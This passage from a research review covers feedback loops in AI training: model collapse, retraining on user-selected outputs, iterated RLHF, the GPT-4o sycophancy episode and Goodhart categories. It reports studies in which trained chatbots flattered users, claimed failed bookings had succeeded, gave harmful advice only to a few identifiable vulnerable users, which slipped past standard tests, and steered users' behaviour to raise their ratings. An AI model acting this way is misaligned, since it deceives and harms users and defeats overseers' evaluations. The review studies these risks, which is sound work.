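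They argue that accumulation is the more realistic assumption for pretraining, because older data stays on the internet after developers train a model. They expect that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare cases. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this assessment of it is not independent. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the severity of collapse may depend on strong assumptions.

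Accumulation is also an imperfect description. A developer with more data than it can train on might use a sample of fixed size, and real text would make up a smaller share of each new sample. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appears to stabilize in this case, but nobody had proved that it must. Developers also train on outputs from other companies' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that few studies have examined the long-term effects.

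In a simple model with only sampling error, the expected number of generations before total collapse, when every output is identical, grows in proportion to the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare cases can disappear much sooner. In the same model, a phrase that occurs only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in one generation, however large the dataset is.

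The share of the web written by models is harder to establish. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day, and put this at a thousandth of what humanity produces. That figure is old for such a fast-growing technology. It also counts all generated words, many of which never reach a public web page, so it does not measure the share of model-written text in a current training set.

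### Training on the outputs people choose

People usually choose which outputs to publish. For example, the image generator Midjourney produces four images for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when developers retrain a model on such choices. In their analysis, each output x has a fixed reward r(x), which represents how much users like it. A user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large, retraining only on the chosen outputs changes the model's distribution p_t to:

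p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

Each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that increases with its reward, so small preferences compound. Suppose half of a model's images are sunsets and half are portraits, and the reward for a sunset is 0.1 higher. A user is about 10.5% more likely to pick any given sunset than any given portrait. Sunsets make up 73% of the images after ten rounds and more than 99% after 50. If users choose between only two images at a time, the change is about half as fast.

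Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn a high reward, usually predicted by a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. After *t* rounds, the result is the same as that of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/*t*, so the penalty weakens with each round. The developer never needs to know the reward, because the users' choices already reflect it.

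Even a perfect model with unlimited data would eventually produce only the outputs with the highest reward, so this narrowing doesn't depend on sampling error. Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of the real distribution, but the average reward stays above its starting level. The real distribution is no longer a stable point, because users keep selecting some outputs more often than others.

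Ferbach and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. When they selected images by a classifier's confidence, retraining amplified the classifier's biases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a model retrained under a fixed preference for airplanes generated more and more airplanes. It also found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who deliberately chose misleading images.

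### When tastes follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift toward what the model shows.

They describe each output x by a list of features φ(x) and users' tastes by a list of weights w_t. The reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and a number τ controls how strongly it affects users' choices. Each round has two updates:

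p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) × w_t + β × (average features under p_{t+1})

In the first equation, p_ref is a fixed distribution of real reference data and η is the share of training data that users selected from the model's outputs. H_t(x) is the factor by which their choices raise or lower the frequency of x. In the second equation, users keep most of their old tastes and move a fraction β of the way toward the model's average output.

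Suppose that the model produces 55% sunsets and 45% portraits, and that users like them equally. With fixed preferences, these shares would never change. But if τ is 1, β is 0.5, users choose from a large number of images and all the training data come from their choices, sunsets gradually take over:

| Round | Share of sunsets | Users' weight on sunsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.54 |
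| 4 | 61% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 71% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 84% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.89 |

Whichever subject started with a 55% share, sunsets or portraits, would take over. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". If half of the training data came from an even mix of real sunsets and portraits, the share of sunsets would fall from 55% to about 50.3% in ten rounds, and a 55% share of portraits would also fall back to an even split.

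Without reference data, any single item can become the permanent winner, but the general theorems prove lock-in only when that item starts with a large lead. If items have completely different features, the proof requires that the winner already make up more than seven-eighths of the outputs and that users' tastes already be close to its features.

With reference data, a contraction argument like the one for repeated retraining proves that there is a single equilibrium, which the system reaches from every start. The proof requires:

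η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}

For τ = 1, this condition limits selected outputs to about 0.28% of the training data. For τ = 5, which Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a share of 50% was low enough in the sunset example.

### Tests with images and news

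Wei and colleagues took an image model trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it for 20 rounds. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images and a simulated user selected 5,000 of them. The model then trained on a total of 5,000 images, which could include real ones. A classifier supplied the features, and β was 0.01.

When none of the training data was real and the initial preference was for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When the initial preference was for cats, cats became the dominant class. When half of the training data was real, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50%. When 90% was real, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares under both initial preferences.

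A second type of image model changed more slowly. After ten rounds, about 59% of its images showed airplanes, and the images had become blurrier. The text test used GPT-2, a small language model, and AG News, a set of news items on four topics. When the test began with a preference for sport and used no real data, sport made up more than 90% of the generated text after ten rounds. However, GPT-2 reproduced its training data imperfectly. Even when it trained only on an even mix of real articles, it generated some topics more often than others.

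These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes. Users began with a strong preference for the class that took over, and at β = 0.01 they keep about 82% of their original preferences after 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues' fixed-preference theory would predict much the same result. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, the takeover was slower because the model's varied early outputs first weakened the preference for airplanes. The runs with 90% real data don't fully test the single equilibrium either, because the two sets of preferences would still have been far apart after 20 rounds.

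Wei and colleagues also propose choosing the reference data to protect particular kinds of content at the lowest cost. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, and assumed that real images of these classes cost the most to collect.

| Reference data | Selected outputs in training data | Cost | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
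| Equal shares of all classes | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal shares of all classes | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mix met the target and cost about a third less than the more expensive alternative. It did this by devoting 97% of the reference data to the four protected classes and including no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it protects only the classes that someone has chosen to protect. The method worked less well on text, where world news reached 14.0%, short of a 15% target, even though 90% of the training data was real. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could also use the method to filter out content.

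### Human writing and the dataset

In most model-collapse experiments, the population that changes is only a dataset. Model-made examples replace human ones or are added to them, but nobody reads the outputs and writes differently as a result. When users select outputs, their choices determine which records enter the dataset, but their tastes may stay the same. In Wei and colleagues' equations, the standard by which users judge outputs also changes, although the experiments simulate the users.

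Human writing can change too. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which writing with a language model altered people's tone, vocabulary and meaning. In other studies they cite, a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions, or AI assistance made their creative work more alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this social loop, which affects a community's language, from the technical loop of retraining. The social loop can operate without retraining. For example, if colleagues take turns revising a document with the same AI assistant, the document's wording may change repeatedly while the model stays the same. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* finds that this kind of repeated processing can increase or reduce the diversity of sentences.

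The distinction affects which remedies can work. Even if a developer could identify and remove all model-written text, some of the remaining human writing would still reflect habits people had picked up from models. An archive from before people widely used language models would avoid this but lack new events and words. Wei and colleagues' guarantee of a single equilibrium assumes that the reference data never change. If newly collected human writing drifts toward the model's style, adding it will do less to restore the original variety.

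## Reward models retrained on the outputs they shaped (2025 to 2026)

Users who pick their favourite images can shape the next image model without anyone measuring what they like. Developers of language models usually try to measure people's preferences by collecting judgements of a model's responses and fitting a reward model to them. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. This changes the responses, so the developers collect new judgements and fit the next reward model to those.

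### One round of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that its developer has already fine-tuned on example answers. One round has three steps:

1. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y).
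3. The developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to write responses with high scores.

The second step typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers y₀ to y₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

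The third step maximizes the average of:

R(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1, a response loses 0.3 points when the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can greatly magnify errors in the reward model. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses ends with a compliment to the user. Raters who compare 1,000 pairs will see only about two of these, so the reward model is trained on very few examples and might score them 0.7 points too high. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by about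 1,100, and about 52% of the policy's responses then end with one. The reward model must now score many responses of a kind that was rare in its training data.

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score but the responses stop improving or get worse. A common remedy is iterated RLHF, in which raters also compare responses from the new policy. In the example, a second set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 1,000 compliments, enough for the next reward model to learn what raters think of them. But the next policy may exploit a different error in that reward model.

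### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating RLHF solves reward model overoptimisation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, so they could compare each policy's score from the smaller reward models with its "gold" score from the larger one. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds, and one with four.

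In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from the starting model. This distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀), measured in nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero. The penalty did little to prevent this because β was only 0.0001, so at 200 nats the penalty was only 0.02 points.

Later rounds reduced the difference between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. When each round's policy restarted from the original model, gold scores in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

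Wolf and his co-authors also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

- **Preference data.** Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked best. Using only the latest data, or an equally large sample from all rounds, worked less well.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models was no better overall than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, averaging scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.
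- **Starting point.** Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

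Pooling the data from all rounds also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the alternatives. A sample from all rounds, equal in size to the latest data, did only slightly better than the latest data alone. This suggests that much of the benefit of pooling came from the amount of data rather than from keeping examples of earlier mistakes. Accumulating data also helped in the model-collapse experiments, but there it helped by limiting the influence of each generation's errors.

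### Why the stability theorem does not apply

Iterated RLHF is a form of repeated retraining in which the developer refits the reward model to responses from a policy trained with the previous reward model.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the 2020 theorem does not guarantee convergence here, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. Suppose the starting model writes two possible responses equally often. With β at 0.0001, the best policy writes the first one 99.3% of the time if its reward is 0.0005 higher, and 0.7% of the time if its reward is 0.0005 lower. The penalty makes the best policy change continuously with the reward, but still very steeply. Training for a limited number of steps may move the policy less than this.

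The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the reward models in the experiment did improve. Farina and Perdomo's random mixture of past models can be stable even when the response is this strong. However, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that such methods require many deployments. In RLHF, each deployment would require training another policy and paying for more labels.

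### When new labels reinforce an error

Retraining can also make an error worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) divides the effect of changing a policy into the change in its score under the current reward model and the change in the next reward model, which will be trained on the policy's responses. Standard training ignores the second part, just as retraining a prediction model ignores how its predictions change the population.

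A simplified example shows how this can go wrong even if every rating is honest. Let *f* be the amount of flattery in a response and 10 − *f*² its true quality, so the best response contains none. Raters score individual responses, but the reward model can only predict a score of *w* × *f*. If all responses contain about the same amount of flattery, the best fit is *w* = (10 − *f*²)/*f*.

| Flattery | True quality | Fitted *w* |
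|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The reward model attributes all of a response's quality to flattery. Because the weight on flattery, *w*, stays positive, each new policy flatters more, until the amount of flattery, *f*, reaches about 3.16 and quality is zero. A policy trained to account for the next refit would flatter less, because its score after refitting is *w* × *f* = 10 − *f*², which rises as *f* falls.

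A reward model that could also learn a constant would learn that flattery lowers quality, provided the responses varied a little. This fits the small-scale tests by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, in which collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They propose a penalty that restores the missing part of the calculation, and report that it prevented collapse in a language model with about a billion parameters.

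Their remedy assumes that true quality stays fixed. If flattery made raters like flattery more, a policy that planned for future reward models could gain by flattering the raters. Carroll and colleagues found the same incentive in recommender systems that plan ahead.

### How the current policy shapes the comparisons

A policy also determines which responses raters get to compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, the update is:

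π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α × π_ref(i)^(1−α) × e^(b × w_t(i))

Here w_t(i) is the chance that a rater prefers response i to one drawn at random from the comparison data. A share λ of those data comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The number b is the strength of each update, so a larger b means a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model. The number α sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy. The reference never changes when α is 0 and is always the latest policy when α is 1.

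The policy settles on a single mix of responses, whatever it starts with, if:

α + bλ‖A‖/2 < 1

‖A‖ measures how far the raters' preferences are from indifference. The policy may fail to settle when preferences form a cycle. For example, raters might prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to funny ones, and funny answers to short ones, each 80% of the time. Training then favours detailed answers when most are funny, short answers when most are detailed, and funny answers when most are short, so the policy keeps changing in response to its own latest outputs.

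Chen and her co-authors prove that an even mix of the three responses is unstable if α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1, where *a* is the preference margin, here 0.3. The table gives the limits on b if all the comparison data come from the current policy.

| α | Certain to settle if b is below | Even mix unstable if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

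Taking half of the comparison data from a fixed source would double every limit above zero. But if the reference always follows the current policy, this half-and-half mix is unstable however weak the updates are.

With a consistent ranking instead of a cycle, the danger is that the policy will write almost nothing but the top response. Suppose raters prefer the first of two responses 60% of the time, and b is 1. If α is 1 and the policy starts with an even split, the first response makes up 73% of its output after ten rounds and 99.3% after 50. If α is 0.9 and the rest of the reference is an even split, the first response's share levels off at 73%, but raising b to 5 brings it back to 99.3%, so the policy would almost never write a response that raters chose 40% of the time.

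Chen and colleagues also ran these equations on preferences constructed from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Stronger updates and a reference that followed the policy more closely increased both oscillation and concentration. Of the sets of preferences they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. They created each comparison by choosing a rating criterion at random, which could itself produce cycles, so these numbers do not measure how common cycles are among real raters. They did not train a language model in this test.

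Comparing the current policy's responses has a clear advantage under more favourable assumptions. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula with fixed rewards, which rules out cycles, and they keep the reference model fixed. With enough comparisons in each round, the policy moves closer to the target, so its next responses provide more useful comparisons. To cut the error from 0.1 to 0.01, this method needs about twice as many comparisons, while a method that only uses the starting model's responses could need about 100 times as many.

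Some real models benefit more than others from judging their own responses. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on comparisons between responses, taken either from the model itself or from an existing dataset. They measured how often an automated judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length.

| Model | Before training | Existing responses | Own responses |
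|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After Zephyr had trained on existing responses, training it further on its own responses raised its score by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for training it on more existing responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied examples at first and high-quality ones later. A weak model's own responses may include few good examples for a rater to choose.

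### Training on reactions from users

In all these studies, the judge's standards stay the same. Ordinary users may be easier to influence than paid raters, because they talk to the model about their own lives and can't always check what it tells them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its chatbot would give a response a heart, which happened to about 0.1% of messages. Meta combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train different versions of the chatbot, then randomly assigned users to them. Hearts were 9.7% more frequent with a small weight on the new reward and 28% more frequent with a larger one.

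The chatbot became more cheerful and its helpfulness score fell, especially with the larger weight. Too much training on hearts also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when ending a conversation on a good note, so the model may have learned to imitate those endings instead of giving responses that users liked.

In earlier tests of ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had trained on hearts directly, so the correlation could not show how the reward model would perform once a policy was trained to maximize its score.

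### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it started to restore the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT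 change over time.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, and a trial that measured approval could not show that approval had become a poor guide to quality.

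This is good evidence that user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward. It also withdrew the update within days, before users' ratings of the flattering version could have much influence on another model. Its account does not show that users came to like flattery more.

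### Models that influence their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated several rounds of training on feedback. Other language models played the users and rated the responses. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new model.

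Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. When a booking failed and the user could not see the error, the model claimed the booking had succeeded. It also agreed more strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

In a follow-up experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations gave high ratings to harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A random check of 100 conversations would miss all of these users 13% of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

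In one set of conversations, the model could also influence the users who rated it. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's advice affected what they did. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later messages higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and they specified in advance how users would react. The result shows that training can exploit this kind of influence where it exists, but not how common it is.

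Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about success but led it to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which RLHF made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. But a rater who misjudges one answer still has the same standards. The judges themselves would be part of the loop only if using the model changed what they approve of and their new judgements trained later models. Wei and colleagues' equations for drifting tastes describe such a loop, but their users were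 simulated too.

As with recommender feeds, a developer could look for this change by having users of the new model and users who kept the old one judge the same archived pairs of responses several months apart. The result would also affect how to use old labels, because pooling every round's labels worked best with a fixed judge. If people's standards have changed, the pooled labels contradict each other, and the developer has to decide which to trust.

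## Which of the four Goodhart categories the loop fits

When training pushes a language model toward compliments that its reward model overrates, the score rises and the responses get worse, which is a Goodhart failure by almost any definition. What follows is harder to classify if developers refit the reward model to the new responses, or if raters come to like compliments more. Whether one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories covers the whole loop depends on how broadly one reads their definitions and what counts as the proxy and the goal.

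### The definitions

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed the categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). He wrote that there are "(at least) four" ways for a proxy to fail when someone optimizes it, and illustrated them with height and basketball:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random person who is seven feet tall would probably play worse than the best player, who by Garrabrant's account is 6 feet 3 inches.
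- **Extremal.** When the proxy is extremely high, conditions may differ from those in which people observed its relation to the goal. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Someone who took up basketball to grow taller would make this mistake.
- **Adversarial.** Optimizing a proxy gives other people a reason to make it serve their own goals. Hopeful players might lie about their height.

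In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant put all four categories under one general definition, in which someone optimizes a proxy that differs from the goal and the statistical relationship between the two collapses as a result. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, as when an employer accepts everyone whose test score passes a threshold. A causal failure needs an action that changes the world, and an adversarial failure needs a second party with different goals.

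The 2018 paper broadened the causal category to include any collapse that results from an action by whoever uses the metric, even if that person understands the causes perfectly. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Both definitions stayed in use, and MIRI, Garrabrant's research institute, repeated the narrower one in *New paper*, its post announcing the 2018 paper.

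Manheim and Garrabrant also divided the adversarial category into cases where people exploit a metric on their own initiative and cases where they respond to an incentive that the regulator created. The second kind is called a "cobra effect". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Residents soon delivered thousands, but people also saw live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money.

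Each category has its usual remedies. For regressional error, one can choose a proxy that tracks the goal more closely or correct the estimate for noise, which Abram Demski and Garrabrant treat in *Embedded Agency* (2019) as an application of Bayes' rule. To avoid extremal failure, one can optimize less hard, for instance by choosing at random among the best options instead of always taking the top one. To avoid causal failure, one can check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. For adversarial failure, Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret from adversaries, but he admits that people understand very little about how to prevent it.

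### Sixteen cases

Each cell of the table gives one case, pairing a category with one of the four things that can move. Three answers follow each case, in this order: whether the category's definition covers the case, whether the category's mechanism is the one at work, and whether the usual remedy would help. The causal column uses the broad definition from 2018. Several of the answers are debatable.

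| What moves | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Applicants who differ in their ability to game: yes, partly, partly | A published formula with large coefficients: no, no, yes | Rewarded savings that do not cause repayment: yes, yes, yes | Credit lines opened to raise a score: yes, yes, partly |
| Outcomes | Students flagged partly by error, who then graduate: partly, no, no | The crowded road: partly, no, yes | Radiotherapy withheld after a bad forecast: unclear, yes, yes | Depositors in a bank run: partly, no, yes |
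| Records | Small samples of a model's own output: partly, partly, partly | A reward model facing unfamiliar responses: yes, yes, yes | Patrols that find the crimes used for the next forecast: yes, yes, yes | Police who delay recording complaints: yes, yes, no |
| Standards | Tastes that follow a chance majority of images: no, no, no | A user who comes to want conspiracy theories: partly, no, partly | A feed that increases interest in what it shows: partly, yes, partly | A chatbot that influences the users who rate it: partly, partly, no |

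The answer to every question is yes in three cases: the rewarded savings, the patrol records and the reward model. This is not true of any case with moving standards.

A remedy for one category of failure can also work on failures outside that category. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert. The main road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it, and a country road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If a navigation service sends everyone down the country road, the trip takes 40 minutes. If it picks a road at random for each driver, both roads take about 30 minutes. Random choice among good options is a remedy for extremal failure, but neither road's forecast was extreme. The delay came from too many drivers acting on the same forecast. Similarly, smaller coefficients reduce gaming by reducing the reward for it, even if every applicant's features stay within the normal range.

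Secrecy works in fewer cases than the adversarial label might suggest. A forecast that nobody sees cannot start a bank run. But hiding forecasts from radiotherapy patients may not help, because they may never hear them anyway, and police officers have to know which complaints they record.

### Arguments for a fit

Score gaming is the easiest case to classify. The lender rewards a feature, which gives applicants a reason to change it, just as Hanoi's bounty on rat tails gave people a reason to cut off tails without killing the rats. Retraining does not remove that reason, since applicants respond to each new rule in the same way.

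The broad causal category fits much of the rest. A bank that raises an applicant's interest rate and a police department that sends more patrols to a district both change the relationship they rely on, like the planner with the windmills. Garrabrant's 2017 post also gives a test for this category. A causal failure should disappear if one only samples cases where the proxy happens to be high, instead of acting to raise it. On days when no service recommends the country road, drivers who happen to take the road with the lowest predicted time arrive sooner. The failure appears only when the service recommends a road based on its forecast, so by this test it is causal.

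In the same post, Garrabrant assumes that choosing an algorithm does not affect how well it performs, an assumption that performative prediction drops. He therefore uses choosing between algorithms by their performance on test inputs as an example of a problem with no risk of causal failure. Choosing a lending model does affect its performance if borrowers respond to the interest rates that result. Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, and deployed models like this one may be such an example.

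For reward models, the extremal category describes a single round well, because the reward model scores responses that were rare in its training data. But other categories can produce similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and training makes answers longer without making them better. This is a causal failure, but the researchers expected it to look like a regressional one in their experiments. They expected no adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but they warned that more capable models might.

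Sampling error in generative models resembles regressional failure because both come from noise, but the resemblance weakens over several generations. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus noise, and the goal and the noise both have a mean of zero and the same variance. A candidate with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected goal score of 2 in every round of selection, if the candidates come from the same population each time. When a generative model trains on its own outputs, the error builds up even if no one selects high scorers, because each generation inherits the errors of the one before.

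### Arguments against a fit

Kehrenberg and colleagues deny that performative prediction is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law". They point out that the environment can change without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure, as when drivers fill a recommended road. The drivers want a short trip, and the service predicts travel time, so there seems to be no separate proxy. A defender of the categories could answer that the predicted time is a proxy for the actual time, and that drivers optimize it by choosing the route with the lowest prediction. The crowded road would then be a Goodhart failure. But so would every performative effect that makes a forecast less accurate, because every forecast that someone acts on would count as a proxy.

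That answer does not help with self-fulfilling predictions, which can make the predicted outcome more common over time, as Fybish and Susnjak note. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital's policy lowered survival from 50% to 30% among patients with fast-growing tumours, while survival among the others stayed at 70%. With equal numbers in each group, the correlation between forecast and survival doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 instead of collapsing, even though more patients die.

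The categories also describe only one act of optimization. They can explain why a published forecast is wrong, but not what happens if the forecaster keeps correcting it. The pollster's updated forecasts settled when the slope was 0.4 and swung further and further apart when it was −1.5. Both campaigns would fall in the same category, because the pollster made the same kind of error each time. Telling them apart requires knowing the strength of the response, which none of the four definitions includes.

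In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant mention that selection can extend over several rounds, as in evolution, where the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next. They left this case out because they did not need it to present the basic effects. Image models that train on the pictures users choose work in much the same way as evolution.

When users' tastes change, the goal is hard to define. A statistical relationship between proxy and goal can collapse only if the goal stays the same long enough to measure both. In Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, clicks under unpenalized reinforcement learning were still a good proxy for users' current preferences but almost worthless as a proxy for their initial ones. The clicks are the same whichever preferences we choose as the goal, so we can't use them to decide which should count.

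### Problems with the categories themselves

The loop is hard to place partly because of the categories themselves. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. Its author later accepted the category but wanted to subdivide it, for example by separating an incentive that points people toward the wrong goal from one that makes it easier to corrupt the information than to do the work.

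The collapse of the British money equation shows why it matters how broadly the adversarial category is defined. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. But the British banks were competing for deposits after a reform, and they had no need to mislead the Bank of England. They belong in the adversarial category only if it includes anyone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Depositors in a bank run would then belong there too, as would almost everyone who responds to a forecast.

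Pagan and colleagues treat "adversarial" as a property of any loop that works through someone's strategic action, not as a separate type of loop. In the papers they reviewed, they found strategic action in loops that change people's features or underlying characteristics, but listed no adversarial examples among loops that change who takes part, which cases enter the training data, or the outcome itself.

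The same forum post argues that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law at all, because using an imperfect proxy does not make it worse. Whether it gets worse depends on how one measures the relationship between proxy and goal. In the example with equal variances, selection weakens the correlation, which is 0.71 in the whole population and 0.52 among the half with the highest proxy scores. But the slope is the same in both groups, with each extra point on the proxy predicting an extra half point on the goal.

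In a reply to the post, Manheim said that he and Garrabrant had described the adversarial category as less clear than the others and in need of more work. He added that failures involving several parties are really single-party failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, explaining the crowded road would require a better account of how drivers coordinate, but not a fifth category.

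### Proposals for a feedback category

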